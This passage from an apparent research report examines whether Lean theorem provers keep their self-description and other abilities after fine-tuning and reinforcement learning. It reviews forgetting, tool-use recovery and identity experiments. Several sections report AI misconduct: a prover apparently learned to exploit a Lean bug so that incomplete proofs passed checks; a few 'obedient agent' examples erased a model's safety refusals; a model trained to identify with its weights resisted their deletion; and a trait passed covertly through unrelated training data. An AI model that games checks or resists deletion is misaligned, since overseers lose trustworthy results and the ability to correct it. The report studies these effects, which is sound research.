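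The stage results suggest that Lean training could create a model's ability to recognise its own output as well as damage it. OLMo-3 gained this ability through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization together, although neither stage trained it on text it was generating at the time. Lean fine-tuning is also supervised training on one side of an exchange, so a prover that started from a base model might learn to recognise its own proofs without learning that it is an AI.

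However, a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), found that post-trained models were less likely to claim text written in another character as their own the further that character's activations were from the assistant's (correlation −0.88). Their ability to recognise their own text therefore seems to centre on the assistant character. If Lean training weakens that character, the ability might weaken too, or it might shift to whatever voice the prover now writes in.

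Both forms of recognition contribute to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own nature and circumstances. Laine and colleagues published an early benchmark for it, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024.

### What Qwen and DeepSeek base models may have picked up

OLMo's base model rarely wrote as an AI, but other base models may have seen more assistant text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns against assuming that recent base models' training data is free of other language models' output. The details differ between the two model families most relevant to provers.

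In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths questions with no template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it a "nearly pure" base model. DeepSeek-Math-7B, from the family behind the 7B DeepSeek provers, answered more often when given a suitable template.

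Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions joined with their answers. They note that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math, the model from which BFS-Prover-V2 was trained, included data from chat models. Such data is much closer to OLMo's fine-tuning dialogues than to stray chatbot quotations on the web. But it may not contain any self-description, since a solution to an algebra problem rarely mentions who solved it. The experiment shows that Qwen2.5 base models behave like assistants, which makes it more plausible that they call themselves AI, but it didn't test whether they do.

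The evidence for DeepSeek-V3-Base is a description of its training data in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the appendix, the developers used ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but they noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI models. Some of those answers probably included remarks about being an AI. If DeepSeek-V3-Base is like OLMo, those remarks would have taught it how ChatGPT describes itself without changing whom it writes as by default.

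Models can also name the wrong maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes mistaken identities to training data that mentions other models and services. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that claimed a false maker named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A prover that says "I am ChatGPT" is wrong about its maker but right that it is an AI, so a tester should score the two separately.

Qwen3 is the most important case because Goedel-Prover-V2 started from its post-trained versions. The closest evidence comes from *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), which gave 206 open-weight models a questionnaire about inner life. Post-training increased claims to warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning in 62 of 67 pairs of base and post-trained versions. The average rise was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

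Post-training changed claims of distress and loss of control much less consistently. It cut agreement with them from 0.47 to 0.08 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but raised it in the 30B model from the previous generation, Qwen3. These questions are about feelings, and the base models had to answer in a different format, so the figures are weak evidence of whether Qwen3 calls itself an AI. They show that self-descriptions can differ sharply even within one family, which is a good reason to test Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B directly before testing the provers.

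### What to expect from each kind of prover

A prover that started from a base model probably had plenty of general knowledge about AI systems but little stable tendency to apply it to itself. This is clearest for the DeepSeek provers. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B fails to call itself an AI, that is weak evidence that Lean training removed anything, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, might well have failed too. This is less certain for BFS-Prover-V2, and for Kimina-Prover if it began from a base model, because the Qwen2.5 base models already behave somewhat like assistants.

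Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras Prover started with more of a self-model because they were trained from Qwen3, which should call itself an AI fairly reliably when asked in its own chat template. If the provers no longer do so in that template, Lean training has changed something. Without the template, even Qwen3 might not identify itself, so a prover's failure to do so would be much weaker evidence of a change.

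## What tests on Lean provers show about lost and recovered abilities

Researchers have measured the loss of other abilities better in Goedel-Prover-V2 than in any other prover that began as an assistant. Chung and colleagues compared how well the 32-billion-parameter version and its starting checkpoint, Qwen3-32B, use external tools. Qwen3 probably acquired much of its tool use and its self-model in post-training, and Lean training gave the prover no practice in either, so what happened to its tool use is some guide to what could have happened to its self-model.

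### The collapse of tool use

A model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, which other software reads and carries out. Suppose the prompt describes a function called `get_weather` and the user asks about the weather in Paris. The model should write something like this:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
```

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests this skill with functions for weather, databases, file systems and other everyday uses. Some tasks need one call and some need several, and the model may have to choose between functions. Other tasks offer only irrelevant functions, and the model should call none of them. Longer tasks run over several turns of conversation.

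Chung and colleagues tested the prover after fine-tuning it on 1.79 million formal maths examples, and again after reinforcement learning (RL). They then fine-tuned each version further on 100 "traces", records of a model searching for theorems and then writing a Lean proof. The table gives the results as percentages, with pass@32 for the two proof benchmarks. The "live" tasks use functions contributed by BFCL's users.

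| Test | Qwen3-32B | Prover after fine-tuning | The same, plus 100 traces | Prover after RL | The same, plus 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, non-live | 89.44 | 4.56 | 83.83 | 18.13 | 85.81 |
| Function calling, live | 81.87 | 6.14 | 72.91 | 18.73 | 69.20 |
| Declining irrelevant functions | 80.00 | 95.83 | 21.67 | 91.25 | 21.67 |
| Basic multi-turn tasks | 63.50 | 0.00 | 17.50 | 0.00 | 19.00 |
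| ProofNet (undergraduate maths) | 13.44 | 21.51 | 25.81 | 22.58 | 26.88 |
| MiniF2F | 14.34 | 84.02 | 81.97 | 87.70 | 83.20 |

Lean fine-tuning almost eliminated function calling, and training on 100 traces restored most of it. However, the drop to 4.56% accuracy was measured in an intermediate version of the prover. The version after reinforcement learning, which appears to be the one the Goedel team released, got 18.13% right. On the simplest tasks, with a single Python function, it scored 46.50%, up from 10.75% before reinforcement learning.

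This partial recovery is odd, because the reinforcement learning used only Lean problems and can't have taught the model to call a weather service. Rewarding correct proofs may have weakened a habit that fine-tuning had made too strong. Or averaging may have restored the ability by moving the weights back toward Qwen3's, since the Goedel recipe ends by averaging the trained model with an earlier one. Chung and colleagues don't mention the averaging and say they do not fully understand why the two versions behave differently. Someone with the weights from just before the last averaging step could run BFCL on them to check whether the ability had already returned.

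### How the 100 traces were made

No available model could write good traces alone. Qwen3-32B could search but was bad at Lean, and the prover was good at Lean but no longer searched. Chung and colleagues therefore had the two models write different parts of each trace:

1. Qwen3-32B receives a problem from a set of roughly 250,000, together with a tool called LeanSearch. The tool takes a query in English or formal notation and returns matching theorems from mathlib.
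2. The researchers keep Qwen3's searches and the results but throw away its final proof. Lean accepted fewer than 1 in 200 of those proofs.
3. The fine-tuned prover reads what is left and writes a new proof. Lean accepts 21% of these.
4. The researchers keep a trace only if Lean accepts the proof and the proof uses at least one theorem that the search returned.

This produced about 18,000 traces. Chung and colleagues chose the set of 100 from these, favouring traces with varied queries, several searches and more use of the retrieved theorems.

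The retrained provers searched in more than 99% of their attempts, and the searches were useful. After training on 100 traces, the fine-tuned prover solved 48 of ProofNet's 186 problems instead of 40, and 45 of those 48 proofs used a retrieved theorem. One problem is to prove that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. The prover searched for "product of nonzero elements of finite field" and found a version of Wilson's theorem that settles it. Without the search tool, it had not written that theorem's name in any of its attempts at the benchmark.

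About half of the retrieved theorems the prover used were ones it could already produce without help, including basic facts such as the associativity of multiplication. This doesn't prove that it couldn't tell which theorems it needed to look up, because the prompt told it to search.

### Suppression or relearning

Chung and colleagues conclude that Lean training suppressed tool use without destroying it. They report that the recovery did not grow in proportion to the amount of retraining data, that it carried over to a different format, and that the prover showed some leftover awareness of tools. They argue that none of this would have happened if the ability had been destroyed.

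The recovery did level off early. Training on 1,000 traces gave 83.50% on the non-live tasks and training on 18,000 gave 80.21%, both slightly worse than with 100. But the amount of training differed much less than the number of traces, because the researchers repeated the smaller sets many times:

| Traces | Passes through the set | Examples processed | Weight updates, at 256 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
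| 100 | 128 | 12,800 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 | 125 |
| 18,000 | 1 | 18,000 | about 70 |

The comparison therefore shows that variety in the data hardly mattered. Finding out how little training was enough would still require testing the prover partway through those 50 updates or training it on 10 traces. There is also no strong reason to expect relearning to be proportional to the amount of data. Chung and colleagues cite *LIMA*, a 2023 study arguing that about 1,000 good examples are enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. If small datasets can teach a base model new behaviour, a fast recovery isn't by itself a sign that the old behaviour was still there.

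Still, 12,800 examples is under 1% of the 1.79 million in the training that accompanied the collapse, even if the prover saw each of the 1.79 million only once. So little training is unlikely to have rebuilt the ability from nothing.

The retraining gave the prover direct practice at writing the kind of JSON object in the weather example, which weakens the argument about formats. Chung and colleagues describe the tool calls in the traces as XML-style and those in BFCL as JSON, and write that the training data contained no JSON-style function calls. But in their training prompt they instruct the model to write a JSON object with a function name and arguments between XML tags, and their sample trace contains one.

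The transfer to new tasks is more impressive. The traces offered only one function, which takes one piece of text. Yet the fine-tuned prover's accuracy rose from 9.00% to 92.50% on BFCL tasks that require choosing among several functions. On single Java functions it rose from 2.00% to 63.00%, slightly above Qwen3's own 62.00%. The 100 theorem searches seem unlikely to have taught either skill from scratch. This is the study's best evidence that much of the ability had survived, although a strong model might also work out some of it from the function descriptions in the BFCL prompt.

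The claim about leftover awareness comes from blending the fine-tuned prover with Qwen3-32B. Chung and colleagues used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which treats the two sets of weights as directions in space and moves along the arc between them. With P for the prover's weights, Q for Qwen3's, t for Qwen3's share and Ω for the angle between them, the blend is:

blend(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × P + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × Q

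When the angle is small, this is almost the same as an ordinary weighted average, (1 − t)P + tQ. The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and gave each blend Lean problems with an instruction to use tools. As Qwen3's share grew, more problems had at least one attempt with a working tool call but fewer had a correct proof, and no blend was good at both.

Chung and colleagues write that the blends mention tools long before they can call them. That would be a sign of partial recovery, but they plot only successful calls and give no figures for mentions. Even such figures wouldn't show whether fine-tuning had suppressed the prover's ability to use tools or erased it. Every blend except the pure prover contains some of Qwen3's weights, and Qwen3 can use tools, so tool use should return as Qwen3's share grows, whether or not the prover had kept any of that ability.

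Another problem is that the searches in the traces came from Qwen3-32B. The retraining taught the prover to imitate the model whose ability it had lost, so it may have put some of that ability back as well as uncovering what was left. Since the two models share a starting checkpoint, the prover might also have picked up habits from Qwen3's text that nobody would notice by reading it.

A very useful control experiment would be to take a similar model that never learned to call functions and train it on the same 100 traces, with the same 50 updates. If it also scored above 80% on BFCL, the traces would be enough to teach the skill, and we could infer little from the prover's recovery about what it had kept. If it scored 20%, most of the prover's recovery would have to come from something already in its weights. On the present evidence, I think suppression is the better explanation for most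 of the basic skill, mainly because the prover did so well on kinds of task that the traces never included.

### What the retraining did not bring back

The prover did not regain the ability to decline irrelevant functions. Qwen3-32B, the base model, declined them 80.00% of the time. The fine-tuned prover declined them 95.83% of the time, but only because it hardly ever called any function. After training on 100 tool-use traces, it declined them just 21.67% of the time. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the traces, in which searching is always the right action.

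Larger training sets raised this score, to 67.08% with about 120,000 examples, while accuracy fell from 93.50% to 83.75% on single Python functions and from 17.50% to 2.00% on basic multi-turn tasks. This looks more like a growing tendency not to call functions than better judgement about when to call them.

Performance on multi-turn tasks generally recovered poorly, although the traces run over several turns. Two kinds of these tasks are especially relevant to a self-model because they leave out a function or a piece of information the model needs, so to do well it has to detect that it can't complete the request yet. Qwen3-32B scored 50.00% when a function was missing and 38.50% when information was missing. The fine-tuned prover scored zero on both, and 100 traces raised each score only to 4.00%.

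Of the BFCL tasks, these come closest to testing whether a model knows its own limits, and their scores are among those that recovered least. The traces didn't include such tasks, so the ability may still be suppressed and recoverable with the right data. Chung and colleagues' headline figure, a recovery to 94% of Qwen3's level, applies only to the non-live single-turn tasks.

### Whether provers still follow instructions

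A prover has to follow an instruction in English before it can answer a question about itself. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, argue that Lean training damages this more general ability. Their benchmark, AMBER, has 200 problems in applied maths, and many of them ask the model to construct something before proving anything about it. A much simpler problem of the same form would be:

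```lean
def x (a b : Int) : Int := sorry

theorem x_works (a b : Int) : x a b + a = b := by
  sorry
```

The model has to replace the first `sorry` with a formula, here `b - a`, and the second with a proof that the formula works. An ordinary theorem-proving task requires only the proof. In harder AMBER problems, the model has to write the update step of an algorithm or rewrite a whole optimization problem in another form.

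| Model | Kind | Success on a single attempt | Problems solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | General | 2.62% | 12 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | General | 1.68% | 12 of 200 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 1.40% | 9 of 200 |
| Kimina-Prover (72B) | Prover | 1.03% | 8 of 200 |
| Goedel-Prover (32B) | Prover | 0.97% | 8 of 200 |

Yang and colleagues call the provers' weakness "tactical overfitting". They say that the provers treat every task as a theorem to prove, and so skip the definition or try to fill it with proof commands. They also found the provers poor at turning an informal description into a formal definition, and they think fine-tuning on proofs likely eroded this ability.

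The numbers are too small to support much of this. The provers solved between one and four fewer problems than the general models, a gap that chance could easily produce, and no model solved any of the 100 hard problems. The general models are also newer and probably much larger. Yang and colleagues did not test Qwen3-32B or Qwen2.5-72B, the models these provers came from, so the results cannot show whether the provers lost an ability or never had it.

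The evidence for the specific failure is mostly two examples from Kimina-Prover. In one, the model used a proof command to introduce variables that were already available. Yang and colleagues call this a lack of "situational awareness", meaning awareness of the surrounding Lean code, not the model's knowledge of what it is. Their detailed error count comes from DeepSeek-R1, a general model, so it doesn't show how often the provers skip definitions. They also report that models in general tend to skip the definition when the prompt doesn't stress it.

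Some failures might have a simpler explanation: the prompt demanded raw code without the usual Markdown markers, and provers have been trained heavily on writing code inside those markers. Chung and colleagues' results make it more believable that provers have become rigid. The benchmark is consistent with this but adds little evidence of its own.

### What people have seen in ordinary use

Informal reports are even weaker evidence, because people post results that strike them and rarely give their settings. But they give some idea of what happens when someone types ordinary English into a prover.

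In a discussion on Zulip, the Lean community's forum, Deming Xu posted the results of four requests made to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B in May 2025. Each asked the model in English to formalize and prove a statement, such as that x = 2 if x³ = 8. The posted code includes formal statements that were not in the requests. So the prover could apparently still work out what to formalize from a plain English request, even though its standard prompt gives it the formal statement. All the answers were Lean code, as the requests required, so they don't show whether it could have answered in English.

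The same discussion revealed that three of DeepSeek's published proofs were incomplete but had passed the team's checks, which matters for testing what a prover knows about its abilities. The proofs used `apply?`, a command that searches for useful theorems, in a way that stopped Lean 4.9.0 from reporting an error. Thomas Zhu, who investigated the bug, first thought the proofs had triggered it by coincidence but came to believe that the model had learned to exploit it.

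Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour by rewarding an attempt that happens to contain the command, so the behaviour doesn't show that the model knows it is being graded. Zhu also suspected that other proofs from the 7-billion-parameter prover had the same flaw. These may include proofs of some of the 13 Putnam problems that it reportedly solved and the larger prover did not, so the 13 proofs need rechecking in a newer version of Lean before anyone uses those problems to test self-knowledge.

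Some Kimina-Prover users reported that the model got stuck repeating itself. In *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (Bailey, 2025), one user described about 60 pages of looping output after asking it to evaluate an integral. Another found that the smallest version, run locally, kept going after it had apparently finished, even on requests like "prove that n*2+1 is odd". The largest version handled the same requests on the demo site without looping. A third user blamed prompts that departed from the recommended template, while Bailey replied that language models in general sometimes loop.

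If a prover responds to "Are you an AI?" with pages of repeated text, the cause could be an unfamiliar prompt or a poor local setup.

Nobody in either discussion asked the model who or what it was. A thread on the official Hugging Face discussion page for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B includes no test of the model, despite its title, "This is not a model aligned for chat and general questions". The post, by a user called Cran-May, is a summary that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about who might use the model. There seems to be no public record of a Lean prover's answer to a question about its identity, not even from Goedel-Prover-V2, whose page includes the code for asking.

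### From tool use to self-attribution

The loss of tool use shows that Lean training can change a prover's behaviour far outside mathematics. Nothing in the training penalised calls to a weather service, yet they almost disappeared. A prover's habit of calling itself an AI could disappear in the same way, but since tool use recovered, that habit might also still be in the weights.

But a prover could lose the ability to use tools and still describe itself correctly. Tool use is a skill with a fixed format, so one missing bracket can make a call fail completely. Self-attribution is a fact that a model applies to itself, and "I'm a language model" has many acceptable wordings. In this respect, the same training would probably damage a self-description less than a score of 4.56% on function calling suggests.

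In another respect, self-attribution may be more fragile than function calling. A BFCL prompt lists the available functions and their arguments, which gives the model much of what it needs. The question "What are you?" contains no hint of the answer, so unless a system prompt supplies one, the prover has to get it from its weights. If that fact is missing, general ability can't replace it, though it might make up for a half-forgotten format.

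The recovery result is even harder to apply to self-models. Searching for a theorem and checking the weather are both tool calls, so practice at one can help with the other. No obvious Lean exercise would give a prover practice at being an AI without telling it that it is one. The 100 traces have the same problem, because their system message begins by describing the model as "a Lean 4 theorem prover". If the retrained versions described themselves as theorem provers, they could have learned that from the system message.

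A recovered self-description could also mislead. After training on 100 traces, the prover called functions well but also called irrelevant ones. A prover retrained on assistant dialogues might similarly say "I am an AI" whenever a question contains the word "you", even when the question is about a character in a story. The answer counts as self-attribution only if it changes when the question is about someone else.

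## What fine-tuning experiments on other models show about forgetting and changed identity

Goedel-Prover-V2's loss of tool use is a single case, and it involves a skill, whereas much of a self-model consists of facts. Researchers have studied the forgetting of facts more closely in models other than Lean provers, and a few have deliberately changed a model's identity.

### How much specialised models forget

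Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from, using multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the further training and wrongly afterwards. Average scores would miss much of this forgetting, because a model that forgets 15% of the questions but starts answering another 5% correctly scores only 10 points lower.

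Some of these losses are just luck, because a model can guess correctly the first time and wrongly the second. For questions with k options, the expected share of such losses is:

chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 60%. A guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so the initial 30% of wrong answers imply that about 10% of answers were correct guesses. The formula assumes that 40% of those turn wrong on the second attempt, so guessing accounts for 4 points of the apparent forgetting. In the example above, real forgetting would be 11 points instead of 15.

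The table gives some of the results after this correction. The last column is the share of answers the model knew beforehand that it could no longer give.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Known before | Forgotten | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1 | 8.7 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1 | 21.4 | 43% |
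| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 17.7 | 28% |
| OpenMath2 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 53% |

Most reasoning training that began from a base model caused little forgetting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the exception, with large losses in every category from common sense to science. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had identical scores before training and lost much less, so the starting checkpoint can't explain those losses.

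Harmon and colleagues read the answers and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. The Nemotron models often put their answers inside Python code. When asked in a chat format who was president of the United States, some coding models answered and then added code. Worked examples in the prompt reduced this problem. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure therefore counts some knowledge as forgotten when the model only failed to give it in the required format.

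Lean provers probably have most in common with the Nemotron and OpenMath2 models, since their training is narrow and they answer in code. Kimina-Prover, which was also trained on informal maths, might be less affected. Larger models may also forget less, since the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost 21% of its earlier knowledge and the smaller one lost 28%.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) reports a more extreme case in a much smaller model. After training only on algebra problems, Flan-T5-Base, with 250 million parameters, fell from 81.0% to 16.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing among the test's three labels would score about 33%, so the drop to 16.5% suggests the model had often stopped giving valid labels. However, Reynolds ran each experiment only once and doesn't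 report a recovery test.

When one in 16 training examples came from the language task, accuracy on that task stayed at 83.8%. That small share was still about 26,000 examples per pass through the data. This result suggests that including a modest amount of ordinary conversation in Lean training could protect a model's self-description, if some of those conversations included it.

Harmon and colleagues also tested model averaging, which the Goedel team used, and found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting. When they averaged OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with its starting checkpoint, the resulting model repeated words without reaching an answer. They suspect the two sets of weights had moved too far apart. The Goedel team's averaged models remained strong at Lean, so the weights they averaged were probably closer together. But strong Lean performance doesn't show that averaging restored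 anything outside mathematics.

### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge in place

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model loses the ability to apply knowledge that it still has. To test for it, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and a few other attributes, so that they could control exactly what a model knew:

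1. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 of these people.
2. They taught it to answer questions about the same people, which it did almost perfectly.
3. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10%.
4. At various points in the third stage, they took a copy of the model, retrained it on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half.

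The retrained copies scored nearly 100% early in the third stage and still 96% at the end. Training on one person's birthday can't teach the model another's, so the model must have kept the facts about the people in the test half.

This is much stronger evidence of suppression than the recovery of tool use in Goedel-Prover-V2, because the retraining data could not have contained the answers. The design would be hard to apply to a self-model, because a model knows too few facts about itself to divide them into halves.

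Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan offered a related explanation in 2024, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They argue that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from its prompt, while much of its ability to do the other tasks remains. One can write the idea as a sum over possible tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

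When asked "Are you an AI?", a prover might assign a probability of 0.99 to the task "write a Lean proof" and 0.01 to "answer a question". Even if it always answered "yes" under the second task, that answer would appear in only about 1% of samples. A prompt that looked less like Lean training could raise the probability of the second task and make that answer more common. The main evidence for this account is that different prompts have restored apparently lost abilities in other models.

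The account makes suppression easy to understand, but it could become impossible to disprove. If every failure can be blamed on the wrong prompt, no result would count as evidence of erasure. The account is most useful when it predicts in advance which prompts should work, such as those least like the Lean template.

### How one shared change can hide many facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism for spurious forgetting. They begin with a very simple network in which each fact links a key, representing the subject of a question, to an answer. The key for fact i is:

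kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

All keys share the component μ, while eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. When the network learns new facts, training also moves its activations for every old fact, by roughly:

change ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors point the same way and the old facts move together towards those answers. The network then gets the old facts wrong, but the differences between them are mostly intact, so reversing the shared movement recovers them. Lasting loss comes from changes specific to each fact, which build up more slowly.

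Palit and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, using facts that the model already knew. They fine-tuned it on either invented people with random employers and cities or real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases. It later recovered when the training data was about invented people, although the training never repeated the old facts, but it kept declining when the data was about real products.

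Their explanation is that a product gives a clue to its manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. The common movement therefore still helps predict the new answers, and training never reverses it. A random name gives no clue, so the model has to learn each person separately, and the common movement eventually interferes with that learning.

Removing the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, even in the model trained on products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

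Lean training resembles the products more than the random names, because almost every correct answer is Lean code and a general push towards writing Lean therefore stays useful. If the mechanism applies, a prover's self-description would stay hidden while Lean training continued, but much of it could still be in the weights. This extrapolates a long way, since the evidence from a pretrained language model comes from one small model and concerns facts about the world. The two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

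### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Provers go through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may cause different amounts of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty, much like the Goedel recipe. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them considerably, especially when the new task was maths.

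The amount of forgetting closely followed how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model:

forgetting ≈ f(average KL(original model ‖ trained model) on the new task)

A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Reinforcement learning usually produced a smaller shift than supervised fine-tuning because it reinforces answers the model already gives some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written.

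However, the source of the training data seems to matter more than the training method. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

If this account is right, Goedel-Prover-V2's self-model was probably most at risk in the first round of fine-tuning, when Qwen3 was trained to imitate proofs from DeepSeek's provers. Later rounds used more of the model's own proofs, which should have changed it less. Tool use partly recovered after reinforcement learning, which fits this pattern, although model averaging could also explain the recovery.

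*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In simulations with simple probability curves, however, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting if the starting model's answers formed a single cluster. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when there were several clusters, which is probably closer to a language model that can both chat and write proofs.

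Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two methods in the reasoning models they studied, but those models also differed in data and size, which could have hidden a real difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 43% of its prior knowledge even though its training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always prevent forgetting when it is combined with other training.

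### Fine-tuning that changes a model's identity

None of these experiments measured whether a model still knew what it was. Zheng and colleagues come a little closer with a test of safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. Those examples directly demonstrated the missing behaviour, so the recovery is weak evidence of what the model had kept. The collapse is more informative because it suggests that a few statements about identity can change behaviour well beyond the statements themselves.

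Hao and Ho found similarly broad effects from their identity dialogues, which contained no preferences or instructions about how to act. A model that had learned to identify with its weights rejected a proposal to delete them 45 percentage points more often than before. It approved shutting down the current version in 74% of responses when an exact copy would remain elsewhere, compared with 18% when an unrelated model would take over. The model therefore used its new definition of "I" to make decisions in situations that the training never mentioned, rather than only reciting it.

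This change took only 150 training steps and a set of small add-on matrices. But all of the training was about identity, so it doesn't follow that training on a million proofs about inequalities would change a model's self-conception as much.

Hao and Ho did not test whether the new identities last through further training, but they plan to release the models. Someone could then take the model that identifies with its weights, fine-tune it on Lean proofs, and ask it at intervals whether an identical copy is itself. The original model almost never answered yes, so a fall in the rate of yes answers from 70% towards zero would show the new identity disappearing from the model's answers. The result would apply most directly to recently added identities, which might be less stable than those from a developer's full post-training.

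### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A prover could also acquire part of a self-model from proofs that never mention one. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same checkpoint or closely related ones.

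A short calculation shows why the starting checkpoint matters. Suppose that the teacher differs from the shared checkpoint by a small change in weights, δ. On any given inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η to match the teacher's outputs, its weights change by:

student's change ≈ η × JᵀJδ

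The overlap between this change and the teacher's is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs are unrelated to the teacher's trait. The calculation fails if the two models started from different weights, because the same change in weights would affect each one differently.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B meets this condition because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, whose written reasoning helped to train it. Training on this reasoning could have moved the prover slightly towards DeepSeek-V3's assistant identity, even if the reasoning contained no self-description. The effect may well have been negligible, since there were only hundreds of such examples and DeepSeek-V3 differs from its base model by much more than the small change in the calculation.

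Goedel-Prover-V2 is more likely to have picked up traits from its own earlier versions, which generated some of its later training data, than from DeepSeek's provers. If those earlier versions had already lost part of Qwen3's self-description, training on their proofs would tend to reinforce the loss.

### Whether unused self-knowledge survives

A self-model might survive Lean training because the proofs never contradict it, or it might fade because the prover never has to use it. People seem to forget through disuse alone, but a network loses unused knowledge mainly as a side effect of learning something else. Its weights change in response to training examples, though some training recipes also shrink weights slightly towards zero.

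Those side effects could be large if Lean problems and questions about the model use the same chat template. But in the biography experiments, the model retained most of the old facts after it had stopped stating them. Most plausibly, Lean training makes self-attribution hard to elicit long before it removes the underlying information.

Long training could still erode individual facts in a self-model, some perhaps more easily than others. General knowledge about AI systems appears in many forms throughout pretraining, but a model's knowledge of its own name and maker may depend on a much smaller set of post-training examples. A prover might therefore forget that it is based on Qwen but still recognise that it is a language model.

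## Measuring self-knowledge with questions and answer probabilities

If Lean training hides a prover's self-description before removing it, one question and one reply will reveal little about what the prover still knows. A better test gives the same set of questions to the prover and to its starting checkpoint and measures how much the answers differ. Where possible, it should also include the checkpoint's sibling, meaning the base or post-trained version of the same model:

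| Prover | Starting checkpoint | Sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Qwen3-8B (post-trained) | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3 (post-trained) |
| BFS-Prover-V2 (7B) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (probably base) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |

Comparing a prover with related models helps explain a low score. If Goedel-Prover-V2-8B does no better than Qwen3-8B-Base, Lean training may have undone what post-training added. If DeepSeek-V3 answers correctly but DeepSeek-V3-Base and the prover trained from it both fail, that prover probably never had the knowledge in a usable form.

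### Why open questions fail

If we test a Lean prover's self-knowledge by asking "What are you?", it is likely to reply with Lean code, and telling it to use English may not help. Chung and colleagues found that Goedel-Prover-V2 went straight to a proof even when the prompt told it to use a tool. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra problems, reports that models altered the import lines or the theorem even when the prompt explicitly forbade it, and gives an example from DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

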